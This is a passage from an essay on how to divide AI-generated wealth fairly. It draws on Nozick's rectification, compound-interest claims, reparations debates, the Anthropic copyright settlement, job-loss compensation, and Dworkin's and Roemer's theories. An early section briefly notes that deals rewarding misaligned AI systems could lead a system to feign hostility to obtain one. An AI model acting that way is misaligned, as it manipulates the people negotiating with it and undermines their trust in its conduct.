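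An engineer who stayed might therefore deserve a large reward or a penalty for the same work. A good outcome would not show which, because the engineer may have been lucky. Vitalik has only medium confidence in his own view and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is heading is unreasonable. If he is right, a fair estimate of the engineer's contribution, based on what people knew in 2026, could be close to zero. The reward would then go mostly to people whose contributions were clearer, such as someone who reported a hidden fault.

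A superintelligent assessor could reconstruct the past better than a committee. It might discover that a particular design had been almost certain to fail. But it would still need a standard for what a careful person should have believed, and a view about which outcomes were good. For example, someone who delayed AI by five years may have prevented a catastrophe but also delayed cures that would have saved many patients.

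### Whether anyone would keep the promise

The rewards would come only after the conduct they were meant to encourage is over. Whoever controls the resources by then may not have made the promise, and has nothing obvious to gain by keeping it. If the clerk is offered 100 units for reporting a fault but sees only a 1 per cent chance of receiving them, the offer is worth one unit, far less than the clerk would lose if reporting led to dismissal.

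Companies that make promises to AI systems face the same difficulty. UmamiCuboid points out that a company cannot guarantee how anyone will treat its models in the distant future, because it may not have the power to give them anything. UmamiCuboid adds that unreliable promises could make human promises in general less believable. The plan in *AI 2040* includes deals that reward misaligned AI systems for cooperating. When a reader asked whether well-behaved systems would get nothing, one of the scenario's authors answered that AI Futures Project would want to reward them too. If only misaligned systems got rewards, a system could gain by appearing hostile enough to need a deal.

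Human institutions may not be much more dependable. One reader of *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that an AI company's board would restrain a chief executive who had filled key positions with loyalists, and asks whether the government would be a real check. Another reader asks for evidence that any chief executive has that much control over the staff.

Hubinger's argument relies on future decision-makers paying because they want their predecessors to have been able to count on the reward. This is possible, and resembles keeping a promise to someone who has died. But an engineer deciding today whether to report a fault has to predict what those decision-makers will do without any record of their behaviour. A government could give the engineer better evidence by paying smaller rewards now, or by placing AI shares in a trust whose trustees must distribute them under published rules. Early payments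 would be less accurate, because it would be harder to tell which actions had helped, but the engineer would have the money sooner.

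## Compensating for past wrongs

Rectification, the third principle in Nozick's theory, means restoring, as far as possible, the holdings people would have had without an injustice. It gives the heir in the example compensation for the robbery sixty years ago, which rewards for production or good conduct do not.

### From the robbery to a payment

A court would first establish what the wrong was, who has inherited the victim's claim and who now holds the proceeds. In the example this is easy, because the grandparent is dead, the heir is the only descendant, and the asset helped fund the owner's business. An heir with three siblings could claim only a quarter. If the robber had gambled the asset away, nobody would hold any proceeds, and the heir could only pursue the robber's estate.

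The court then has to estimate what would have happened without the robbery. The simplest assumption is that the family would have kept the asset and reinvested everything the asset earned. If the asset earns a return of r per year above inflation, 50 units grow to 50(1 + r)^60 after sixty years.

| Interest rate | Heir's claim | Left from 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 |
| 1% | 91 | 909 |
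| 3% | 295 | 705 |
| 5% | 934 | 66 |

The size of the claim depends more on the interest rate than on almost any fact about the robbery. Doubling the asset's value would double the claim, but raising the rate from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies it by ten. At just over 5.1 per cent, the heir could claim the entire windfall.

No rate is obviously correct. A low rate might reflect the return on safe savings, and a high one the return on company shares. The family might also have spent some of the returns. If the asset had earned 5 per cent a year and the family had spent half of that, the heir would have inherited about 220 units rather than 934. But the robber would also have deprived the family of sixty years of extra spending. The court could avoid interest altogether by tracing the asset. If the asset supplied a tenth of the capital behind the owner's business, the heir could claim a tenth of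 the windfall, or 100 units, though the heir's compensation would then depend on how well the owner happened to do.

Estimating what would have happened can require a moral judgment as well as facts. Suppose it was wrong to use the writer's texts without permission. If the owner had respected the writer's rights by not using the texts, the writer would be no richer today, so the writer has lost nothing. If the owner had bought a licence instead, the writer could have charged anything up to 800 units, the amount the texts added. With a licence fee of 400 and 5 per cent interest for the heir, the writer's and heir's claims total 1,334 units, more than there is to share out. Paying the same fraction of each claim would give the heir 700, the writer 300 and the owner nothing.

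At lower interest rates, some wealth is left over, and rectification does not determine who should get it. If only the heir has a claim and the rate is 3 per cent, 705 units remain. The owner could keep them all. Dividing them equally would give everyone 176 and bring the heir's total to 471. Splitting them in the proportions of the Shapley value would give the owner 423 and the writer 282. Rectification therefore needs a second rule for dividing the remainder, which at low rates is most of the wealth. The clerk, who lost work through no one's wrongdoing, gets a share only if the second rule provides for one.

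### Whether an innocent holder has to pay

In *Present Payments, Past Wrongs*, the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson argues that only the wrongdoer owes compensation. If a thief steals a machine and sells it to a buyer who suspects nothing, the thief owes compensation to both the victim and the buyer. Taking the machine from the buyer without refunding the price would create a second victim. Narveson therefore rejects taxes to repair old injustices, since most taxpayers had nothing to do with them.

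But if the thief cannot pay, one of two innocent people has to bear the loss. Narveson leaves the loss with the original owner, for little reason except that the buyer now has the machine. English and American courts usually make the buyer return the machine, because a thief has no title to pass on, though the buyer may sue the thief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* finds a different answer in Locke, who thought that the victor in a just war could take reparations from the estates of those who had wrongly fought it, after reserving something for their innocent wives and children. The children inherit less because their parents' estates were already in debt, not because they are being punished for a crime. This argument applies to an owner who inherited a business from a robber, but hardly to one who borrowed from a bank where the robber had an account.

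### When the records are missing

Nobody could trace most of the world's wealth in this way. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick suggests a substitute that rests on two assumptions: victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and the poorest people are the most likely to be victims of the gravest injustices, or their descendants. If both are true, a society might come close to rectification by making its worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls defended much the same policy for quite different reasons.

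Nozick admits that this example may be implausible, and thinks each society needs a rule of thumb suited to its own history. Although he is famous for opposing redistribution, he also concedes that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the payments. Narveson considers this concession a mistake, because taxpayers would be paying for other people's crimes.

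If we count only the windfall and the losses from AI, the clerk is the worst off. To make the worst-off person as well off as possible, we would then give the clerk 325 units and the others 225 each, which leaves everyone 225 ahead. The heir gets more than the claim at 1 per cent interest but less than at 3 per cent, and the clerk gets the most although nobody robbed the clerk's family. A rule of thumb like this might be roughly right for millions of people and still be wrong about many of them, so there is no reason to use it if the heir can prove the robbery.

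### Descendants who would not otherwise exist

Claims by descendants face a puzzle called the non-identity problem. *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* illustrates it with Robert, a descendant of slaves. Compensation normally makes people as well off as they would have been without the wrong. But if slave traders had not kidnapped Robert's ancestors, those ancestors would have met other people and had other children. Robert would not exist, so it seems he cannot be worse off than he would have been without the kidnapping. The same problem may apply to the heir of a robbery victim, since a robbery can change when a couple conceives a child.

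The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* considers one reply, a threshold view of harm. Under this view, a past wrong harms Robert if it has caused him to live below some decent standard, so he doesn't need to compare his life with one in a world without slavery. But a prosperous descendant has no claim under this view, however terrible the wrong was.

A better reply, which the philosopher George Sher and others have developed, appeals to a more recent wrong. *Black Reparations* gives the hypothetical example of Tom and Beulah, who are free after years of slavery but receive no compensation and cannot exercise their rights as citizens. Their daughter Eulah grows up poor as a result. Slavery came before Eulah's conception, but the government continued to wrong her parents after she was conceived. If it had stopped then, Eulah herself would have had a better childhood.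 If nobody compensates Eulah, her children can make the same argument.

This need not make the claim smaller. If the heir was born 25 years after the robbery, the grandparent's claim had grown to about 105 units by then at 3 per cent interest. A payment of that size at the heir's birth would have grown to the same 295 units by now.

The heir can also argue that they inherited a right to repayment. The robber owed the grandparent 50 units, and the right to collect that debt was property that passed to the heir. Whether the heir would have existed without the robbery is then irrelevant, just as it is when someone inherits the right to collect an unpaid loan. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* objects that, in the case of American slavery, it is doubtful whether such claims exist and unclear how large they are, that other sums would have to be subtracted from them, and that no present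 person or institution clearly owes them. These are serious difficulties for claims from the distant past, but most of them don't arise when a police report documents the robbery and the victim has only one grandchild.

Some people argue instead that the victim is a group, such as a nation, that would have existed even without the wrong. According to *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the philosopher David Heyd denies that this avoids the problem.

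### Claims that fade

Sher (2004), in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights*, accepts that people may deserve compensation for the effects of wrongs done before their birth, but asks how far back such claims can reach. He argues that later choices weaken these claims. The more a family's present position results from what its members have since done or failed to do, the less it matters what they would have had without the original wrong.

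Suppose the stolen asset was a shop that would have earned 5 per cent a year if the family had worked in it every day, and 1 per cent if they had let it to a tenant. The family never did the extra work, so it would be odd to give the heir all of the 934 units that the work would have produced. After two centuries, almost everything a family would have had depends on choices like whether to do that work.

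*Intergenerational Justice* answers that claims are still likely to be strong for the first couple of generations, and that people are responsible only for choices they were able to make freely. A family too poor to send its children to school did not choose the low wages those children later earn. Some claims may grow, because the wrongdoer's descendants can turn their inheritance into further advantages. Sher's argument is also weaker against an inherited debt, since the laziness of a lender's children does not excuse the borrower from repaying the loan. The argument is a good reason to prefer a low interest rate, but not to cancel the 50 units.

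### When circumstances change

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks that an injustice can end without anyone correcting it. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's, which is unjust because the invaders already have enough water. Then all the nearby waterholes dry up except the one they invaded. Justice now requires that the invaders be allowed to share it, so in Waldron's terms, circumstances have superseded the injustice.

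Waldron developed the argument for countries such as New Zealand, where he grew up in a family descended from settlers. The British Crown bought 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people for a little over £14,750 and left them 35,000 acres. An official tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. But the country's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and most people, Māori included, live in cities. Waldron finds it incredible that justice could require the same division of land now as it did then. His reason is that circumstances have changed, not that time has passed, so a very old wrong may still be an injustice today if circumstances have changed little.

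Changed circumstances can defeat a claim to the land without defeating a claim to money. For Waldron, whether the invaders should compensate the first group is a separate question, and he accepts that descendants may be due apologies and at least symbolic payments. In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison argues that changed circumstances may supersede a claim to get something back but not a claim to repair. Douglas Sanderson objects, in a paper abstract carried by Turtle Talk (2011), that the wrongs against Indigenous peoples are still going on. If Harrison is right, Waldron's argument does little to weaken the heir's claim, because the heir wants payment and not the original asset.

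### Reparations as a way to build a just world

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes two common views of reparations in *How to Repair the Planet*, a conversation with William P. Jones. One is that reparations make up for the harm that slavery and racial domination caused to people alive now. The other is that they restore good relations, for instance between African Americans and the federal government. He thinks both leave in place the system that produced the harm. His own "constructive" view is that reparations are the project of building a more just world, and that history helps determine who should pay for it.

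To decide who owes compensation, Táíwò borrows the idea of strict liability, under which someone may have to pay for damage without being at fault. Most of the cost would fall on those who have gained most from slavery and colonialism, including multinational companies and the rich countries. He also supports cash payments to the descendants of people enslaved in the United States. On this view, nobody has to choose between 1 and 5 per cent interest. It also avoids the non-identity problem, because it doesn't require imagining Robert's life in a world without slavery.

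A reviewer of Táíwò's *Reconsidering Reparations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that strict liability generally falls on whoever caused the damage. In the case Táíwò cites, a shipowner who tied a ship to a dock during a storm had to pay for the damage to the dock. People who benefit from old injustices did not cause them. The reviewer suggests that basing their responsibility on the benefit would suit Táíwò's aims better.

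It is also unclear why past wrongs should matter if a just world would help everyone who is poor. Táíwò replies that some disadvantages would remain even if everyone were treated equally. For example, giving everyone health insurance would still leave Black mothers worse off unless medical training also changed. This is a good answer for large groups whose losses nobody can calculate, but it is less satisfying for the heir, who can prove a debt and may want the money rather than a better world.

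### Pirated books and data work

Many of these difficulties don't arise for wrongs committed in building AI, because most of the victims are alive and the companies still exist. In the best-known case, authors sued the AI company Anthropic over books it downloaded from two pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Under this ruling, the wrong was in how the company obtained the books.

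Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026. This comes to about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Copyright owners give up their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025.
- They may still sue over later conduct, and over anything its models generate.
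- Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and all copies made from them.
- The authors' lawyers receive about $101.6 million, not the $187.5 million they had requested.

The list contains 482,460 works, and owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last in September 2027.

The $3,000 is not an estimate of what authors would have earned otherwise. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book for $30, the author would have earned a few dollars, and Alsup's ruling would have allowed the company to train on it. If authors had been able to demand a licence fee, some might have earned far more. Copyright law makes such estimates unnecessary by setting a range of damages, from $750 per work for ordinary infringement to a maximum of $150,000. At the maximum, the listed works would have cost Anthropic about $72 billion.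 Some authors complained that the settlement was too low, but the court thought they might have received nothing at trial.

A flat sum is easy to administer, but it pays as much for a little-read manual as for a bestseller. It also gives authors no lasting share of AI wealth. The whole settlement is about 15 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The payment may not be compensation for training. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as material used to train the chatbot Claude, but Anthropic says neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it has released commercially.

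It is harder to say whether badly paid data work is a wrong. According to an article in The Daily Star, workers in the Global South earn as little as $1.50 an hour. Tiwari's *Who Will Bear the Cost of AI Colonialism* adds that data workers remove violent and hateful material from datasets, which harms their mental health, and that people often take these jobs because they cannot find better ones. Nozick would see no injustice in low pay that someone accepted voluntarily, even if their alternatives were worse.

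Someone who thinks employers owe a minimum wage can calculate the debt. A worker paid $1.50 an hour loses $4,700 in a year of 2,000 hours compared with $3.85, the median minimum wage that Kandpal and Raffel used. But the same worker may be better off than with no job. As with the writer's licence, whether the company owes compensation for low pay depends on whether it should have paid more or was free not to hire the worker at all. Psychological injury is a clearer wrong, especially if the employer hid what the work involved, because people can't consent to a danger they don't know about.

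### Slavery, colonial rule and who owns AI

Older wrongs helped determine who had money to invest in AI. Philosophie.ch (2023) applies Nozick's principles to the profits of slavery. The enslavers were not entitled to their holdings, so they could not pass on a just title, and every later transfer was unjust too. Taken literally, this casts doubt on who is entitled to a large part of today's capital. Profits from plantations went into banks, railways and universities, where they mixed with other money, so nobody could trace a pension fund's share in an AI company back to a particular plantation.

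Compound interest makes the amounts almost impossible to agree on. A dollar of wages that an enslaver withheld in 1860 comes to about $5 in 2026 at 1 per cent annual interest, $135 at 3 per cent and $3,300 at 5 per cent.

Campaigns for reparations have nevertheless gained support. The African Union and the Caribbean Community have formed an alliance and a fund to pursue them, according to African Business' *What form should slavery and colonialism reparations take?* (2025). Coel notes in *The case against reparations for slavery and colonialism* that the United Nations has voted to call the Atlantic slave trade the "gravest crime against humanity". These campaigns mostly seek payment from governments. William Darity and Kirsten Mullen argue in the Samuel DuBois Cook Center's *Reparations would shake up American capitalism* that the American federal government should pay because it sanctioned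 slavery and legal segregation.

Writers who connect AI with colonialism usually object to what companies are doing now. The journalist Karen Hao, in an interview for the AI Now Institute, argues that calling poorer countries "data rich" makes it easier to extract their data, minerals and labour. Sabelo Mhlambi, who helped draft the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, complains that AI takes data from marginalised communities and delivers profits to the already wealthy, as Stanford HAI reports. In *Computational reparations as generative justice*, Eglash, Robinson and colleagues (2024) come closer to joining the two debates by advocating "computational reparations", a move away from extraction and towards an economy in which value circulates back to the people who create it.

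Táíwò's view could support a larger claim on AI wealth, but it fits a tax on large fortunes in general better than a special charge on AI. He wants multinational companies in the Global North to bear much of the cost of repair, and AI companies are now among the most valuable of them. However, a company founded in 2021 gained from colonialism only indirectly, and an old landed fortune may have gained much more. A government that accepted Darity and Mullen's case could also raise the money by taxing AI profits, without accusing the companies of wrongdoing.

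### What abundance changes

One common objection to reparations on this scale is that nobody could afford them. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The Reparations Dilemma* (2026) warns that a just claim might set off a financial crisis in the system on which poorer countries rely for aid. Rapid growth would reduce this danger. If a debt D grows at a rate r each year, and the payer's annual income Y grows at a rate g, the debt after t years, measured in years of income, is

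(D/Y) × ((1 + r)/(1 + g))^t.

Rapid growth makes compensation for past wrongs easy to pay only if the interest on the debt stays well below the growth rate. Suppose a country owes one year's income. If the debt grows by 3 per cent a year and income by 30 per cent, after ten years the country owes only about a tenth of a year's income. But 3 per cent would be hard to defend if other investors were earning 30 per cent, since the victims' descendants could have invested the money too. With interest at 30 per cent, the country would still owe a full year's income after ten years, and at 35 per cent it would owe nearly one and a half years' income.

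Abundance created by AI also affects some kinds of claim more than others. On the threshold view, claims lapse once AI has lifted everyone above the decent standard, but inherited debts remain. Waldron's argument might even favour the original owners. In one version of his story, the invaders may stay only until they can practicably move elsewhere. If machines could dig new waterholes cheaply, the original owners could have theirs back. This would help people who claim empty land more than people who claim the site of a city, because cheap machines would not give the city's residents a reason to leave.

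In a very rich world, descendants might care less about money than about acknowledgement. *Intergenerational Justice* suggests that the living can have duties to dead victims, such as publicly acknowledging that others wronged them. A memorial can do this without calculating interest. However, the article adds that the reasons for a symbolic payment are also reasons for a real one where that is possible.

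The philosopher Daniel Loewe holds that the legitimate expectations of present citizens should take precedence over historical claims. This argument is strong when applied to a house someone has lived in for forty years, but weaker when applied to an AI windfall that nobody has received yet. Governments could therefore set aside part of the windfall for historical claims before people come to depend on it. Shareholders who have paid high prices for shares in AI companies would object that they already depend on it.

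## Compensating for job losses and unequal starts

The clerk is 100 units poorer although nobody wronged them, so rectification does not help them. Other people are poor without having lost anything, because their parents had nothing to pass on. The clerk and these people can all ask for compensation without blaming anyone. The clerk compares their life before and after AI, while people with a poor start compare their position with that of people who began with more.

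### The Kaldor–Hicks test

A rule that allowed only changes that harm nobody would forbid nearly every invention. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. If the owner gains 1,000 units by replacing the clerk, who loses 100, the change passes because the owner could pay the clerk 100 and keep 900. It would fail if the clerk lost 1,100.

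The change passes the test whether or not the owner pays. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. He wrote that whether to compensate the landowners was "a political question" on which an economist could hardly give an opinion (quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, agreed that this was a question of distribution, and that there was no principle for answering it that everybody could accept. Passing the test therefore shows that AI has made the total larger, but it doesn't show that the clerk has been treated fairly.

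Hicks did want economists to think about the losers. He complained that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", and recommended judging each reform together with a scheme to compensate them, including the scheme's own costs. If the taxes needed to pay the clerk discouraged 50 units of production, the net gain from the AI would fall from 900 to 850. That is still large, but the costs of compensation might exceed the gain from a reform that adds little.

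Hicks treats inventions differently. In a footnote he considers the "hard-boiled" view that losers should get nothing because they ought to have allowed for the risk, and says that this is probably decisive for inventions. A clerk can allow for some risks by saving or learning a second trade, but few could save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, and no second trade is safe if machines can do nearly all of them.

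*Harming Irreparably* criticises the use of the test to defend financial liberalisation, which economists supported although they knew it would harm many people. Some defenders of the test argue that almost everyone gains overall from a long series of changes, even without compensation, because those who lose from one invention gain from the next few. This defence works only if the losses fall on different people each time. It fails if AI keeps moving income from workers to the owners of machines, because the same people then lose each time.

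The test can approve both a change and its reversal, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose the clerk has two hours of lessons with a human teacher and the owner has one hour with an AI tutor. A change leaves the clerk with one human hour and the owner with two AI hours. Both would rather have one hour of each kind than two of the same kind. The change passes because the owner could give the clerk an AI hour, which would leave the clerk better off than before the change and the owner no worse off. But reversing the change would also pass, because the clerk would have two human hours again and could give one to the owner. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. The problem does not arise in the four-person example, where everything comes in the same units.

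### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Governments have sometimes tried to pay actual compensation. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes the longest-running American attempt, Trade Adjustment Assistance. From 1962 it offered money and retraining to people who lost their jobs because of imports, though unions called it "burial insurance". Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. The programme later grew, shrank and grew again before Congress let it lapse in 2022.

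Ordinary unemployment benefits do not cover most of what these workers lose. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005) attributes most of their losses to lower pay in their next jobs. Someone who earned $50,000 a year, spent six months out of work and then earned $40,000 a year for ten years would lose $25,000 while unemployed and $100,000 afterwards.

Researchers disagree about whether the retraining worked. A 2012 evaluation by the research organisation Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed non-participants. After four years, participants earned almost as much as non-participants, but they had given up so much income while training that the programme's cost to society exceeded its benefits by $53,802 per participant. Four years may be too short to see the benefits, and many participants finished training during the Great Recession. Participants may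 also have differed from non-participants in ways the data did not show.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this last problem in a study of about 300,000 workers. Each application went to a government investigator, and some investigators approved far more cases than others. Workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help depending on who handled their case, much as in a lottery. Those who took the help gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the areas with the highest unemployment, workers who got help were also more likely to change industry or move to another region.

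These results are encouraging, but the gain in yearly income had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date. He estimates the annual return on the programme's costs at between 0 and 9.1 per cent. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the workers whose cases succeeded never used the help.

AI might make skills obsolete sooner. In a simplified example, if the yearly gain started at $10,000 and fell steadily to zero over ten years, it would total $50,000. If it fell to zero in three years, it would total $15,000, less than the roughly $20,000 that the training alone cost. Hyman leaves open whether his findings apply to automation.

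A smaller part of the programme paid workers over 50 who took lower-paid jobs part of the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. According to Leibenluft, this wage insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than it cost.

The programme's worst failure was missing most of the people it was meant to help. Imports from China may have destroyed as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and officials put more effort into keeping ineligible people out than into letting eligible people in. Proving that AI was responsible would be even harder, because a clerk might lose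 a job after the employer bought an AI system, after a rival did, or after customers started doing the work themselves with a chatbot.

### If the work does not return

All of this help depends on people being able to find another job. If they can't, retraining is no use, and wage insurance pays nothing because there is no new wage to top up. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation*, Parr (2022) argues that societies can embrace automation as long as they create new job opportunities for the people whose livelihoods it destroys. A government could still do this under full automation by reserving some work for people, but at some point it would be paying them to do work that machines do much better.

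The alternative is to replace lost wages for as long as people would have worked. A 40-year-old clerk who earned $50,000 a year would receive $1.25 million by the age of 65, and a 60-year-old colleague with the same salary would receive $250,000. A graduate who had never had a job would receive nothing because they had lost no wages, even though their prospects may have suffered most.

Tying payments to old wages also preserves old inequality. If a lawyer earned $300,000 and a cleaner $30,000, replacing their full wages would give the lawyer ten times as much as the cleaner for decades, even though neither would be working. Leibenluft thinks it would be perverse to give someone who lost a well-paid job to AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. He proposes better support for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, with targeted help only as a supplement.

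A general minimum income would be simpler, since nobody would have to prove why they were out of work. In the four-person example, paying the writer, the clerk and the heir 100 units each would make up the clerk's loss, but it would cost the owner 300 units instead of 100. With millions of claims, it might save a good deal of money on lawyers and officials, and the writer and the heir would gain as well.

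But a flat payment does not account for some losses. People rely on their wages when they take out mortgages and have children, so losing that income harms them differently from never having had it. This justifies some extra help for the lawyer, but not for life. A supplement that fell to zero over five years would give the lawyer time to sell the house. After that, it is hard to see why a salary from 2026 should still determine anyone's income in 2050.

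### Insurance against a bad start

Dworkin had a method for choosing the level of the minimum. His auction with equal tokens does nothing for people born with a serious disability or without talents that others will pay for. He therefore imagined an insurance market in which everyone has the same money to spend and knows how common each misfortune is, but not whether it will happen to them. According to Pomona College, the government then works out what policy people would buy on average, collects the premiums through taxes and pays the benefit to everyone who has the misfortune.

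Suppose everyone expects to earn 100 units, but AI will cut some people's incomes to 20. A policy that makes up the missing 80 costs each person 8 units if one in ten is affected, and everyone ends up with 92. If six in ten are affected, it costs each person 48 and everyone ends up with 52. If AI cuts everybody's income, the policy is useless, because each person would pay 80 to receive 80.

Workers therefore cannot insure one another against the end of work. The pool must also include the owners of AI, so we have to imagine that people do not know whether they will own any. Suppose the four people in the example did not know which of them they would be. Together they will gain 1,000 units and lose 100, so full insurance would leave each 225 units ahead. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible would give the same result.

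Dworkin did not expect people to insure so fully. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains that he wanted payouts low enough that nobody would avoid work to collect them. That reason no longer applies when there is no work to avoid. High premiums could still discourage people from building or investing in AI, so the imaginary buyers might choose less than full cover.

Critics object that nobody bought this insurance, so it cannot turn bad luck into the result of a choice. That seems correct, but the method may still be a fair way to set taxes and benefits, since it stops people from favouring themselves. A more troubling objection is that the average policy might not pay enough for a severely disabled person's housing, food and care, and it would be little comfort to them that most people would have taken the gamble. A government could answer this by setting a minimum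 payment based on needs and using the insurance method only above it.

### Roemer's comparison of equal effort

In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer separates people's circumstances, which they cannot control, from their effort. He groups people by circumstances and ranks the members of each group by effort. He treats people at the same rank in different groups as having tried equally hard, so he thinks they should do equally well.

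In the following invented case, three people have parents who own AI shares and three have parents who do not. Effort is the hours a week each person studied when young, and income is what each earns as an adult.

| Rank within the group | Shareholders' children | Other children | Income of each after transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort | 10 hours, income 40 | 5 hours, income 10 | 25 |
| Middle | 20 hours, income 60 | 10 hours, income 20 | 40 |
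| Highest effort | 30 hours, income 80 | 15 hours, income 30 | 55 |

Roemer compares someone from the poorer group who studied for 10 hours with the shareholder's child who studied for 20, rather than the one who also studied for 10, because circumstances affect effort itself. Ten hours may be harder to manage for someone with an evening job and no quiet room. After the transfers, people who tried harder than others in their group still earn more, but their parents' shares make no difference.

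Transfers may reduce total income, and then full equality could leave both groups worse off. Roemer therefore chooses the policy that maximises

(1/n) × Σ min(income in group A at rank i, income in group B at rank i),

where n is the number of ranks and the sum runs over all of them. Without transfers the lower incomes are 10, 20 and 30, which average 20. If full equality discouraged people so much that the incomes became 15, 25 and 35, the average would be 25. A milder tax that gave the poorer group 20, 30 and 40, and the richer group more, would be better, with an average of 30.

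The result depends heavily on what counts as a circumstance. If the list includes parents' wealth, schooling, health, genes and temperament, each group may shrink to one person, leaving no differences within groups to attribute to effort. If it includes only parents' wealth, the method rewards people for being healthy or clever.

Once there is little paid work, effort may no longer affect income. If every shareholder's child receives 60 units from inherited shares and every other child receives 20 from the state, incomes don't differ within either group. Roemer's method, though designed to reward effort, then has no differences to preserve and gives everyone an equal 40 units.

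Saving could replace work as a form of effort. The same ranking would apply, so a poor person who saves 5 per cent of their income might count as equal to a rich person who saves 50 per cent. Caring for relatives or studying could count too, but officials would have to decide which activities deserve a reward, and people would learn to do them to satisfy the officials. Machines might also take over care, and *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* considers a future in which they do most unpaid work as well.

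Past effort raises a different problem. A 60-year-old cleaner has worked for forty years, while a 20-year-old has never had the chance. Treating date of birth as a circumstance avoids penalising the younger person, but then the cleaner's forty years earn no more than the share given to the highest-ranked person among those who never worked. Many cleaners would find that insulting. A temporary supplement for older workers might be a reasonable concession, though Roemer's method would not itself provide one.

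### Claims from other countries

Losses from AI will cross borders more easily than compensation. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose a job to an AI system whose owner pays taxes in California. Countries that sell office work or factory labour to richer ones have the most to lose, and so do families who depend on money from relatives working abroad. Countries with scarce minerals or cheap energy may gain. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones under full automation, which could also hurt people who never had an export job.

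The Kaldor–Hicks test is still easy to pass for the world as a whole. But no government can tax the winners in California and pay the losers in Manila, so none can decide Kaldor's political question of whether to compensate the losers. Trade Adjustment Assistance helped only people who had worked in the United States.

The arguments for compensating the clerk do not depend on nationality. Nobody chooses where to be born, so country of birth looks like a circumstance in Roemer's sense. Dworkin's insurance leads to very large claims if people do not know their nationality either. Suppose AI made every American 100 units richer and nobody else any richer. Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity, so full insurance would leave everybody 4.2 units ahead, and each American would give up nearly 96. People might well choose much less cover than that, but they would probably choose some.

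Rawls's principles favour the worst-off within a society, but he rejected such a rule between societies. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he imagines two equally rich countries. One decides to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax it for the benefit of the second. The argument is persuasive when applied to the adults who made the decision, but less so for children born afterwards. It also applies poorly to AI, since hardly any poor country had the option of building an AI industry and turned it down.

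The practical objections are more serious. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, report that under earlier agreements poorer countries supplied genetic resources for research but usually failed to receive their share of the benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. They name four obstacles to sharing the benefits of AI: governments treat AI as a matter of national security, countries have no agreed rules on access, companies see little profit in poorer markets, and many of those markets lack the schools and infrastructure to use AI well. Security concerns are a good reason to restrict dangerous models but not to withhold money. A cash transfer would not help anyone build a weapon, and it could reach someone in a village without reliable power.

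AI companies could also help by charging less. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, find that an AI developer can do more for social welfare by lowering its prices than by extracting large profits, and can charge poor countries less than rich ones. This needs no treaty, though the company would have to stop customers from buying cheaply in one country and reselling in another. Lower prices would help a farmer who wants advice or a clinic without a doctor. But a call-centre worker who has lost $400 a month would gain little from paying $2 instead of $20 for a subscription.

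Wiaterek and Snoeij also fear that benefit-sharing will make poorer countries dependent on the United States or China, which could use it to win allies, as they do with foreign aid. They would rather find out where these countries have bargaining power. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, and could demand help in developing its own systems in return for access to its market. An agreement that both sides need is more likely to last than a gift. Bargaining would do less for a small, poor country such as Malawi, which has few customers to offer and whose people may have a stronger claim to the benefits.

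## What people judge fair

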